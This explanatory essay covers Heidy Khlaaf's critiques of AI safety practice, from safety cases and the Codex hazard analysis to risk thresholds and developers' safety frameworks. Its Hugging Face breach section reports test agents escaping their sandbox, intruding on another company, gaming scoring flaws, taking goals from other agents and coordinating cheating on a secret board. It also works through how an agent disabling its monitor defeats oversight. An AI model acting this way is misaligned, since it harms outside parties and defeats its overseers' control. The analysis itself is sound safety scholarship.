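# Heidy Khlaaf's critiques of AI safety practice

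## Safety engineering at Adelard and OpenAI

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studies the AI industry. Khlaaf argues that AI developers have adopted the terms of safety engineering without its methods, and that AI systems in war and critical infrastructure should meet the same standards as other dangerous technology. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or assets, including when it works as intended. Khlaaf learned safety engineering on conventional software before turning to AI. The institute's biography, *Heidy Khlaaf*, mentions safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants.

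Khlaaf's doctorate, from University College London, was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software against its specification. By 2019, Khlaaf was a research consultant at Adelard, a London firm that assesses safety-critical systems, according to a speaker's page, USENIX's *Heidy Khlaaf*. Khlaaf was next a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI, from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to the introduction to an interview, AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. A copied social-media profile, upcarta's *Dr Heidy Khlaaf*, also lists the drone company Zipline as a past employer, without dates. It lists Khlaaf at the security firm Trail of Bits by March 2023, when a paper on assessing the risks of AI systems came out there. According to Best of AI's *Women in AI* (2024), a press profile still listed that job in March 2024. Khlaaf had moved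 to AI Now by 2025 and still worked there in September 2026.

Khlaaf's link with the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, is through Robin Bloomfield, who worked at both Adelard and City. While at Adelard, Khlaaf wrote papers with Bloomfield, and these list Adelard as Khlaaf's only affiliation.

### Hazards, risks and safety cases

A hazard is a condition that can lead a system to cause harm, such as a camera dazzled by low sun on a car that steers by it. Risk is a hazard weighed by how likely it is and how severe its harm would be. Assurance means building justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim for it. The usual vehicle for that confidence is a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. (AI developers now write documents under the same name, and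 whether these deserve it is in dispute.)

Adelard's notation for such arguments is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is an assertion about the system, evidence is the factual material at the bottom, and an argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. A claim without a justification is an assumption. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test result to confirm or refute, so the engineer works down from it towards the evidence. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists five permitted moves: split a claim into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, make it more precise, calculate or prove it, or attach evidence to it directly. In a full case, each move also needs a side claim to justify its use in that context.

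Take a self-driving car that detects pedestrians with a camera and a learned model. A fragment of its case might run:

1. Claim: the car is acceptably safe for driverless trips in one town, in daylight, below 30 miles an hour.
2. Sub-claim: the car detects pedestrians in time to stop for them.
3. Sub-claim, made measurable: the detector identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second.
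4. Argument: results on labelled street video are a fair guide to results in this town.
5. Evidence: on a public set of such videos, a published tracking program lost 19% of pedestrians over 20 consecutive frames, or about one second.

The conditions in the first line are the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work properly. The figures in lines 3 and 5 come from safety case templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. They offered the 80% as a plausible claim for the technology at the time.

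Writing the case out this way shows that line 3 does not support line 2, even if the evidence is accepted. A car that misses one pedestrian in five is not detecting pedestrians in time to stop, and at 30 miles an hour it also travels about 13 metres during the second that line 3 allows.

The Adelard authors would call the doubt about line 5 a defeater, meaning a reason why a claim might fail. Following informal logic, they distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the car drove at a pedestrian. An undercutting defeater removes the grounds for believing the claim, though the claim may still be true.

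One of the pedestrian figures weakens line 3, which relies on repetition. A detector that misses someone in one frame has another nineteen chances within the second. The best tracker in the same comparison missed about 24% of the people in each frame. If those misses fell at random, it would miss the same person in five frames in a row less than once in a thousand times. Yet this tracker lost 22% of people for most of their time in view. The likely explanation, which Bloomfield and colleagues raised as a possibility, is that the tracker misses the same people again and again, so extra frames help very little.

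An engineer who meets this defeater can collect more evidence, narrow the claim (a lower speed, a simpler road) or change the design. The Adelard papers favour design changes that reduce the need to trust the learned part. One such change adds a safety monitor, a simpler piece of conventional software that slows or stops the car when conditions or outputs leave a permitted range. The monitor misses wrong outputs that fall inside that range. Another combines different sensors. Five sensors that are each right 90% of the time give a correct majority verdict 99.1% of the time, provided that they fail independently. They will not fail independently if the same kind of pedestrian was missing from the training data for all of them.

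### Why standards and test miles are not enough

Much of the software industry assures its products by following a standard. In 2019, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and their co-authors justified bespoke arguments for learned and autonomous systems on the grounds that validated standards for them did not yet exist. That gap alone would be temporary, but the Dstl templates describe a deeper problem. Standards for critical software generally require engineers to trace each requirement to a part of the design and to a test. With a neural network, a requirement such as "detect pedestrians" traces at best to the whole network or to a broad body of training data, and nobody can write down formally what all pedestrians look like to a camera. An auditor can therefore confirm that the developers followed a process and still not know whether the detector works. The team was not hostile to standards, and recommended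 a British specification on security and safety in connected vehicles that Adelard itself had developed.

The other shortcut is to drive many miles and count the crashes. With no other evidence, a car's makers need about 3/*p* miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure per mile is below *p*. For a failure that should happen less than once in 100 million miles, they need about 300 million miles without a failure.

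Prior knowledge can shorten the drive, and the templates describe a method for using it. Let *X* be the unknown chance of failure per mile and *F* the engineers' belief about *X* before the test. After *k* failures in *n* miles, their confidence that *X* is no greater than *p* is

Pr(X ≤ p | k, n) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) ÷ ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1−x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x).

Nobody can justify a complete specification of *F*. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the car fails less than once in 10,000 miles, and a lower bound on the failure rate, which can't be zero because machinery breaks. It then uses the least favourable version of *F* that fits. If the starting belief is strong enough, the required mileage becomes feasible. But that belief has to come from evidence about the design, data and training, so the miles can strengthen a safety case but not replace it.

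Miles driven are also evidence only about the software version that drove them, and developers update the software often. Bloomfield and colleagues judged it probably infeasible to carry confidence over from one version of a learned component to the next, because engineers cannot explain what has changed inside it.

The public data at the time were weaker still. California required companies to report disengagements, when the human driver took over or the system gave up control. The best company in 2019 had 76 per million miles, down from 195 for the best in 2016. The reports left out the type of road, and companies differed in which events they chose to report. As an example, the templates use 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles to claim, with 95% confidence, that the car would have at most 89 crashes per million miles. This in effect treats every disengagement as a crash, which is surely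 too harsh. Still, the example shows how little the data could establish, because the bound is roughly twenty to forty times the human crash rate. The document gives that rate as about 2 per million miles in one place and 4.7 in another.

### What the Adelard papers left open

If process and mileage fall short, another option is to prove properties of the learned component directly. This was Khlaaf's own field, but the 2019 paper gives a discouraging assessment of it. Researchers had concentrated on pointwise robustness. A classifier is robust at an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image in a small neighbourhood of *x*. The paper argues that the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary, that the usual mathematical measure of closeness matches human vision poorly, and that no one can list in advance every image a car will meet. An attacker can also cover up a stop sign instead of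 making subtle changes to pixels.

The ordinary code around the model was easier to examine. The team ran static analysis, which inspects a program without running it, on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision system written in C. They found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero and many unchecked memory operations. Some of these errors could cause the program to load wrong but plausible weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model detects. A car could then misread a road because of a conventional programming error that tests of the learning method aren't designed to find. The team knew of no comparable tools for Python, the language used for much machine-learning software.

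The following year, in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) outlined an assurance case for a whole vehicle, from its top claim down to the evidence for a single sensor. They called building a complete case an open problem. In their view, methods for verifying learned components were too immature to support claims about behaviour, and some vision algorithms might never be verifiable against the properties that matter for safety. They also said that some companies entering the field knew AI well but knew little about classical safety engineering. Khlaaf later made this criticism much more forcefully.

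Benchmarks measure average precision over a set of images, while a safety case needs the chance of failure each time the car depends on the sensor. The Dstl templates list the lack of a validated way to convert one into the other as a matter for further research. Scores can also vary by country. One traffic-light detector scored 0.85 on German test images, 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones. With a map of where to expect the lights, the same approach identified 96% of red lights within 100 metres, so a better system can make up for a mediocre component. The templates leave human operators to future work and do not cover the ethics or legality of autonomous weapons. They assume a transport vehicle or a surveillance drone with passive defences only.

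In 2021 the evidence for the method consisted of two workshops and favourable comments from reviewers, and the next step was to apply the templates to a specific vehicle. The papers make a strong case that CAE shows where evidence is missing, but they do not test whether teams that use it build safer machines.

### The hazard analysis of Codex

The final Dstl report appeared in February 2021, when Khlaaf was already at OpenAI and working on a very different product, Codex. This was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code so that it could write programs from instructions in English. Unlike a car, which drives on roads, Codex had no fixed environment, and its users could ask it for almost anything. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how the team adapted a standard safety technique to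 it.

The team began by measuring what Codex could do. They acknowledged that this reversed the usual order, because a conventional analysis starts from engineers' knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody had that knowledge for Codex. Existing tests scored the finished code, but the team graded the instructions by difficulty. Their scale, borrowed from formal specification, was based on how abstract the request was, how many variables depended on one another, and whether parts of the program had to run at the same time.

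The 2021 version of Codex did well on short, familiar tasks that fitted inside one function. It could handle two or three related variables but tended to fail with four or more. It failed every time at concurrent code that needed correct synchronisation, and it could not design a program across several modules. Its successors have long since surpassed these results.

The hazard analysis proper looked for sources of harm in six areas, among them applications, alignment, system design and economic effects. (Alignment here meant how far the model's behaviour matched what the user intended.) Each hazard received a severity from 1, catastrophic, to 4, minor, and a likelihood from A, frequent, to E, improbable. The scheme follows an American military standard, but the authors widened its idea of harm to include discrimination, manipulation and errors of judgement with serious consequences. The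 combined code determines who may accept the risk. They published three worked examples:

| Hazard | Rating before controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Users build weapons or other safety-critical systems more easily | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Generated code builds in bias against some groups | 2B: unacceptable, stop and rectify | 2C: undesirable, senior management decides |
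| Faulty code in the prompt leads to more faulty code | 2B: unacceptable, stop and rectify | 2C: undesirable, senior management decides |

Help with weapons ranked below biased and buggy code because Codex was so bad at complex systems. The authors warned that this risk could grow as models improved, so they wanted the capability tests repeated throughout the product's life. Their unrated list of pressing hazards also includes insecure code, lost programming jobs and programmers who stop checking what the tool suggests.

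The ratings after controls deserve less confidence than those before. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that how far each measure reduces a risk was still an open question, so the ratings in the last column were judged rather than measured. In the weapons row, limits on use lower the severity from catastrophic to major, but the paper does not explain why a rate limit would make a weapon less deadly. Khlaaf and colleagues also acknowledged that they had too little data for numerical probabilities, that the capability tests took a great deal of expert labour, and that changing one word in a prompt could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

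In its biography of Khlaaf, the institute, her employer, calls the framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs". The paper cannot confirm this because it covers only one company's product. The analysis identifies hazards, ranks some of them and proposes controls, but it is not a safety case because it includes no argument that Codex was acceptably safe for a stated use.

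## Why Khlaaf separates safety from alignment

Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, which is making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human intentions or values. Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this usage lets developers skip the work that safety requires. Khlaaf wrote the report at Trail of Bits, which was opening a practice to assess AI systems for clients and promoted the report's framework alongside it in *We need a new way to measure AI security*.

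The argument depends on what engineers call a requirement, a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the intent or needs of the people it serves. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment states what people want a system to do.
2. A statement of what people want a system to do is a requirement.
3. A system can meet its requirements and still cause harm.
4. Safety means preventing harm, including the harm a system causes while meeting its requirements.
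5. So evidence that a system is aligned is not enough to show that it is safe.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A car that takes its passenger across town by the fastest legal route has met its requirement, but engineers still have to ask what happens when a child runs into the road. Their answer becomes a separate safety requirement, such as an automatic brake. A developer whose test of safety is whether the model does what they intended never asks that question.

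Khlaaf argues that even if a developer writes "cause no harm" into a system's intended values, the system still needs risk assessment and oversight, because complex systems with unknown ways of failing will produce harms that nobody foresaw. This seems right, and engineers treat aircraft and reactors the same way, even though their designers intend no harm. Khlaaf's objection that measures of alignment are subjective is weaker, because the report defines safety as preventing "undesirable" effects, and somebody has to decide which effects those are.

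Khlaaf also draws the stronger conclusion that alignment should not count as part of safety at all. The five steps do not establish this, because something can contribute to safety without being enough to ensure it, as brakes do in a car.

### Techniques borrowed from other fields

The report's other criticisms concern methods that AI researchers had taken from engineering. One method is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a machine might fail and what would follow. It suits hardware, because parts wear out or suffer radiation damage at random, and engineers have measured how often. But a software fault, such as two processes wrongly writing to the same variable at the same time, has a definite cause and stays until someone changes the design. Counting random failures does not find that cause, and examining each part for failures misses harm that arises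 when all the parts work as designed.

Engineers of conventional software give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), a graded limit on how often it may fail when needed, and use stricter development methods for higher levels. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods, including formal verification, do not yet carry over to machine learning. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The methods still matter for the ordinary code around the model, and Khlaaf cites research in which an invalid number in such code caused uncontrolled acceleration.

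Security engineers protect a system from its surroundings, while safety engineers protect the surroundings from the system. Some researchers had proposed paying people to find harmful behaviour in AI systems and ranking the results with DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats. Khlaaf objects that such scores are subjective and rate individual flaws rather than the system's design. Her report still gives security work a role, because a threat is one kind of hazard and threat analysis can form part of a wider safety assessment.

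In security, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use "red-teaming" to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and updating the model afterwards. Khlaaf would call this boundary or stress testing, which uses extreme or unusual inputs to reveal unknown ways of failing. She worries that the name "red-teaming" gives false assurance, because a customer who hears it may believe that somebody tested the developer's defences.

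According to the report, Khlaaf's own earlier hazard analysis of Codex also had shortcomings, because it listed sources of harm too general for a systematic search and did not make clear how to repeat the analysis across many applications.

### Operational design domains and the risk matrix

Khlaaf's remedy begins by narrowing the question. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular rules, and they have no procedure for a generic vehicle. A general-purpose model is close to a generic vehicle, with so many possible uses that nobody could list all its risks. Khlaaf therefore borrows the operational design domain (ODD) from self-driving cars and asks for a separate assessment of each intended use. The assessor works through these steps:

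1. Fix the application and the level of detail, such as the whole product or one component.
2. Go through five categories that describe the domain, including entries that look harmless, and ask what could go wrong where they interact.
3. Record each hazard with its source, the event that triggers it and its possible effects.
4. Score the hazard for severity (1 to 4) and frequency (A to E), as in the Codex analysis.
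5. Choose mitigations, which become safety requirements, then score again and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

The only hazard that the report scores comes from a neural network that classifies images of skin as cancerous or benign:

| Category | What the assessor considers | Entry for the skin cancer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or defence | Human health |
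| Users | Everyone involved, including people whose data trained the model | End user |
| Vector | Where in the system the harm arises, such as a sensor or an interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, religion and others | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, money or computing power | Data |

The users category also distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop". Developers often cite a human in the loop as a safeguard without explaining what that person is supposed to do.

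In the example, the training data represents some groups poorly. The trigger is a person using the classifier on non-white skin, and the effect is a higher chance that the classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign. Khlaaf scores this 2B (critical and probable), a score that meant stop and rectify for Codex. The report does not explain why she chose it. Category 2 covers discrimination that may lead to physical harm, as well as serious errors that affect many people. But a missed skin cancer can kill, and death belongs in category 1, so another assessor could defend 1B.

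The letter is harder to justify than the number. The chance that one use of the tool misses a cancer on non-white skin is

P(non-white patient) × P(cancer | non-white patient) × P(miss | cancer, non-white patient).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of a clinic's patients are non-white, that 1% of those have skin cancer, and that the classifier misses 40% of their cancers. It would then miss a cancer in a non-white patient about once in every 830 uses (a probability of 0.0012). A clinic that ran the tool 50 times a day would miss one roughly every 17 days. The same model would have a different rate in a clinic with different patients, which is a good argument for specifying the domain before scoring anything.

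Khlaaf allows assessors to use numbers like these but gives no scale for converting them into letters. She also leaves estimating likelihoods out of the report's scope and calls finding the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem. Half of every score therefore depends on the assessor's judgement, so the complaint about subjective security scores applies to this matrix too.

The template's cells for mitigations and for the second score are blank. One possible mitigation is to add images of darker skin to the training data and test again. Another is to limit the tool to patients for whom its makers have shown it works. That would lower the risk of missed cancers but also deny non-white patients the tool, a new harm that should show up under the category of protected characteristics.

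A clinic can at least measure the miss rate, using images whose diagnosis doctors already know. Large language models are harder to assess. Later in 2023, Khlaaf told an American government agency in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* that nobody yet fully understood these models' capabilities or how they could fail. Khlaaf recommended first measuring capabilities, as the Codex team had done, but in a specific application. Benchmark results would then serve as evidence for a stated claim, which independent auditors would examine. Khlaaf also acknowledged that the full process would be too rigorous for low-stakes uses.

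### The Hugging Face breach

Alignment researchers can use Khlaaf's own definitions to argue that alignment training is safety work. If an agent that acts against its developers' intent is itself a hazard, then training that makes this behaviour rarer would reduce risk. An incident in July 2026 offers evidence for both sides.

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, AI agents left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they obtained information that raised their test scores. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had disabled the models' usual guardrails to measure their full ability. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor the system it used for such evaluations.

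Khlaaf blamed people, telling NBC News in a remark listed by the AI Now Institute that the cause was "a task with poor parameters" rather than an AI acting without human control. The test environment could still connect to a service for downloading software, and Khlaaf told Booth that it was therefore never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg in September that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data.

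OpenAI's later disclosures support much of this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw models escaping their sandbox, the walled-off test environment, in late May and let the evaluation continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff spotted one escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents broke out again two days later and nobody noticed. Staff shut them down only after the intrusion at the other company. A red team in the security sense is meant to expose this kind of slow detection and response.

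Weak isolation allowed the agents to get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. OpenAI's investigation also found that the agents exploited flaws in the test's scoring, kept working on tasks that appeared impossible when they should have stopped, and sometimes adopted goals from other agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explained in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, told Scientific American that the incident was a case of "misspecified goals".

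Khlaaf's account is close to Torr's. In a post on X quoted by Common Dreams, Khlaaf objected to the word "rogue" and wrote that people were confusing autonomy with "faulty reward functions". A reward function is the score that a model learns to maximise in training. Alignment researchers have long studied what happens when it is faulty, so part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, sides with Khlaaf in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, stressing that people chose to switch off the safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. He told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and doesn't imply that the model had malicious goals of its own.

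For this test, Khlaaf has the stronger argument about what should have come first, because a sealed environment would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents' reasons for leaving. The test also illustrates the third step of the 2023 argument, because its purpose was to attack software, and even a perfectly obedient model with that ability is dangerous in the wrong hands. Khlaaf suggested to Booth that companies put more effort into abilities that help defenders, such as writing secure code and patching flaws, which would reduce the hazard at its source.

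Isolation is a less complete answer for agents in everyday use, because they need access to real systems to do their work. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that staff patch the escape routes they find but cannot patch everything "that a creative AI can do". Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, that a long-running agent acquires new capabilities as it works, so its overseers need to reassess the risk after each change. An ODD that engineers never revisit would not meet that need, although Khlaaf intends ODDs for use throughout a system's life.

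During the test, the agents also set up a secret message board where they swapped ideas for cheating, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An agent that disabled its own monitor would be harder to reconcile with Khlaaf's position.

Such an agent would undermine a basic calculation in safety engineering. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If these failures are independent, harm gets through once in 100,000 tasks. But if the agent also disables the monitor whenever it attempts harm, harm gets through about once in 1,000 tasks, so the monitor adds almost no protection. Engineers in Khlaaf's tradition would rightly answer that no agent should have the access to change its own monitor. The developers' intentions also matter, though, because an agent that respected them would leave the monitor alone even if it had access.

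In the terms of Khlaaf's matrix, better alignment lowers the frequency of a hazard, and isolation limits its severity. Khlaaf's papers are compatible with this role for alignment. The Codex analysis treated alignment as one source of hazards, and the 2023 report allows an ODD to include properties drawn from alignment research. Alignment is therefore part of safety, though this doesn't show that it can replace the rest. Boyan Milanov, Khlaaf's colleague, claimed only that it cannot replace the rest, telling Politico that alignment would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety", in a quotation on the AI Now Institute's press page.

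### Whether extinction claims can be tested

Khlaaf is more dismissive when alignment researchers warn of human extinction. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the warning and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Khlaaf told CNN that "you need to be able to prove or disprove" scientific claims, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Khlaaf also called such threats "fear-mongering" in a remark to Nature, and expressed much greater concern about AI's unreliability where lives are at stake. The AI Now Institute lists both remarks.

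A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Hubinger's forecast of a 10% risk is hard to falsify, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be consistent with it and no one could check it after extinction. Published estimates also vary widely and evidently do not come from a shared method. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives 99.99% for the researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, and a risk far below that of nuclear war for Yann LeCun.

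People who have little else in common with Khlaaf make the same complaint. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mechanize objects that they rely on parables and offer no theory that data could refute.

In defence of the extinction view, *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a comment piece in New Scientist, points out that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. It argues that people could still bring about the disaster knowingly, since many might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them rich and powerful and a 1% chance of killing everyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the book's title to shouting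 a warning at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, without waiting to see the result. The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, though, because people know from earlier cases what poison does.

In *AI safety "isn't scientific" but that doesn't matter much* (2026), Andy Masley, who defends work on AI safety, accepts that nobody can clearly test claims about existential risk now. He replies that the same is true of forecasts of war with China and of nuclear deterrence theory, and that people still have to reason about those subjects.

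Engineers in Khlaaf's own field also reason about disasters that nobody has observed. They can make a safety case for a car without waiting for a rare crash, because the case rests on smaller claims they can check. Arguments that AI could cause extinction also contain smaller claims that tests can support or undermine, such as that capable agents will exceed the limits set for them or interfere with oversight. The Hugging Face breach is evidence that agents can exceed their limits, but it falls far short of showing that AI could kill everyone.

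The burden of proof is another difficulty for Khlaaf. In the 2023 response to the NTIA, Khlaaf explained that a regulator grants a licence only when the developer's safety case is convincing. Critics do not have to prove that a reactor will melt down. A developer who used the demand for falsifiability as a reason to ignore a hazard would reverse that rule.

Khlaaf is right to ask for concrete causes and sequences of events, because developers can't respond to a warning that names neither. The 2023 hazard template is a reasonable place to start. Someone who fears extinction could enter a source, trigger, domain and effect, and engineers could then check each entry. The severity would be 1, and the frequency would be a guess, as it was for the skin cancer classifier.

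## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

Even an exact rate of missed skin cancers would not tell a clinic whether to use the classifier, because somebody must first decide how many missed cancers are too many. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have taken such decisions for themselves. (Sarah Myers West is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute.) They distinguish risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or person is willing to bear, from a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

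1. How much harm people should accept in return for a technology's benefits is a question of values, so in a democracy accountable bodies should answer it.
2. Engineers then estimate the risk and show whether a system stays below the threshold.
3. No accountable body has set thresholds for AI systems.
4. Developers have therefore chosen their own, and they also judge whether their systems meet them.
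5. So companies that gain from deploying AI decide how many deaths are acceptable.

The nuclear engineers Griesmeyer and Okrent proposed the same division of labour in *Risk Management and Decision Rules for Light Water Reactors* (1981). They called setting safety goals a mainly social and political task, and estimating the risks a technical one.

### Starr's nuclear limits

Khlaaf and West take their model from Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors. Starr observed that societies can count harm in two ways. On an individual scale, each further day of a person's disability counts as worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. On a purely societal scale, only the total number of days counts, so the two cases are equally bad.

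Engineers now use these terms a little differently. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a year, and societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people. Suppose a million people live near a plant that might kill one of them every year, or might kill 10,000 at once every 10,000 years. Each resident's annual risk is one in a million either way, but a government could reasonably set a stricter limit on the rare disaster.

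According to Khlaaf and West, Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the societal scale, while democracies use both scales. They infer that American AI policy, with its military priorities, has moved towards an autocratic scale. The inference is weak because American proposals for reactor safety routinely included societal limits too. Their complaint about who sets the limit is stronger, and it applies whichever scale a country uses.

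*Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) proposed an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 per million people, which Starr equated with the normal risks of daily life. He set the design target at 10⁻⁸. His abstract converts this to 0.1 deaths per million people, and Khlaaf and West repeat that figure, but the correct conversion is 0.01, or one expected death per century among a million people instead of one per decade. The error is probably in the conversion, not the exponent, because *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Solomon and Nelson, 1982) also lists Starr's goal as 10⁻⁸.

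Solomon and Nelson's review for the RAND Corporation makes the nuclear precedent look much less settled than Khlaaf and West suggest. They compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. The limits on an individual's annual risk ran from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, and equally plausible reasoning could produce answers orders of magnitude apart. They thought a gap as wide as Starr's, a factor of 10,000, might cancel the benefit of having a number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had not yet defined words such as "adequate" and "reasonable" numerically.

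Khlaaf and West acknowledge that thresholds can take decades to establish, and they credit American thresholds to broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. But many of the thresholds proposed in 1982 came from engineers and industry groups, and Starr had founded the electricity industry's research institute. It seems harmless for technologists to propose a number, but it becomes a problem when a company adopts its own proposal without needing anyone else's approval.

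### What a numerical target demands

Once a threshold exists, engineers can calculate how reliable a safety function has to be. Khlaaf and West illustrate this with safety integrity levels:

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

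Take an invented chemical plant where a tank overheats once every five years, and where overheating kills the operator beside it unless something shuts the tank down. Without protection, the operator's risk is 0.2 deaths per year. To reach Starr's upper limit, a shutdown system has to reduce the risk by a factor of

0.2 ÷ 0.0001 = 2,000.

The safety system must therefore fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed (0.05%), which puts it in SIL 3. A learned model that caught 99% of overheating events would leave the operator's risk at 0.002, twenty times the limit. Engineers would also need about 6,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system met the target.

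The calculation works because it applies to a specific plant. Nobody can say how often a comparable failure would occur in a general-purpose model with no stated use. Nor can the table be used to determine how much risk is tolerable, because the required safety level depends on how much harm people have already agreed to accept.

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people. This seems too strict when a machine would take over a person's job. If a clinic's doctors miss 20% of skin cancers and a classifier misses 10%, patients have reason to prefer the classifier, even though neither error rate would be acceptable in a nuclear reactor. But the comparison would be misleading if the classifier's misses fell mostly on one group of patients, so it cannot be the only test.

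### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and West accuse developers of "safety revisionism", or keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meanings. They mainly criticize frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers link dangerous model capabilities to safeguards. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, companies all name tiers of risk in these policies and promise specific measures when a model reaches each tier. The major American developers committed to such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

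Google DeepMind's framework included a "safety case with red-team validation", in which the company would base a robustness target on a safety case. Khlaaf and West object that this reverses the proper order. A threshold should come from an analysis of what society will tolerate, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. A developer who derives the target from the safety case can set it at a level the system already meets. Khlaaf and West also object to DeepMind listing the safety case among its safeguards, because a safety case is the argument that the safeguards are good enough.

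Anthropic's 2023 policy described "affirmative cases" that its models would not autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and West point out that the policy left "autonomously", "undermine" and "catastrophe" undefined and gave no probability. An engineer could not tell what evidence would refute such a claim.

DeepMind had already dealt with the objection about targets before the paper came out. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, the safety case assesses the safeguards, and a company body must find it adequate before general release. But the company decides what "adequate" means, so the objection about who sets the threshold still applies.

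Anthropic's record since 2023 is mixed. In October 2025, it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The report described specific ways the model might do harm and judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". This is much more concrete than the 2023 wording, but "very low" is not a threshold. Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic later dropped a safety guarantee for new releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found in July 2026 that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. The institute ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. A threshold that a company can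 relax under competitive pressure is hardly what Khlaaf and West have in mind.

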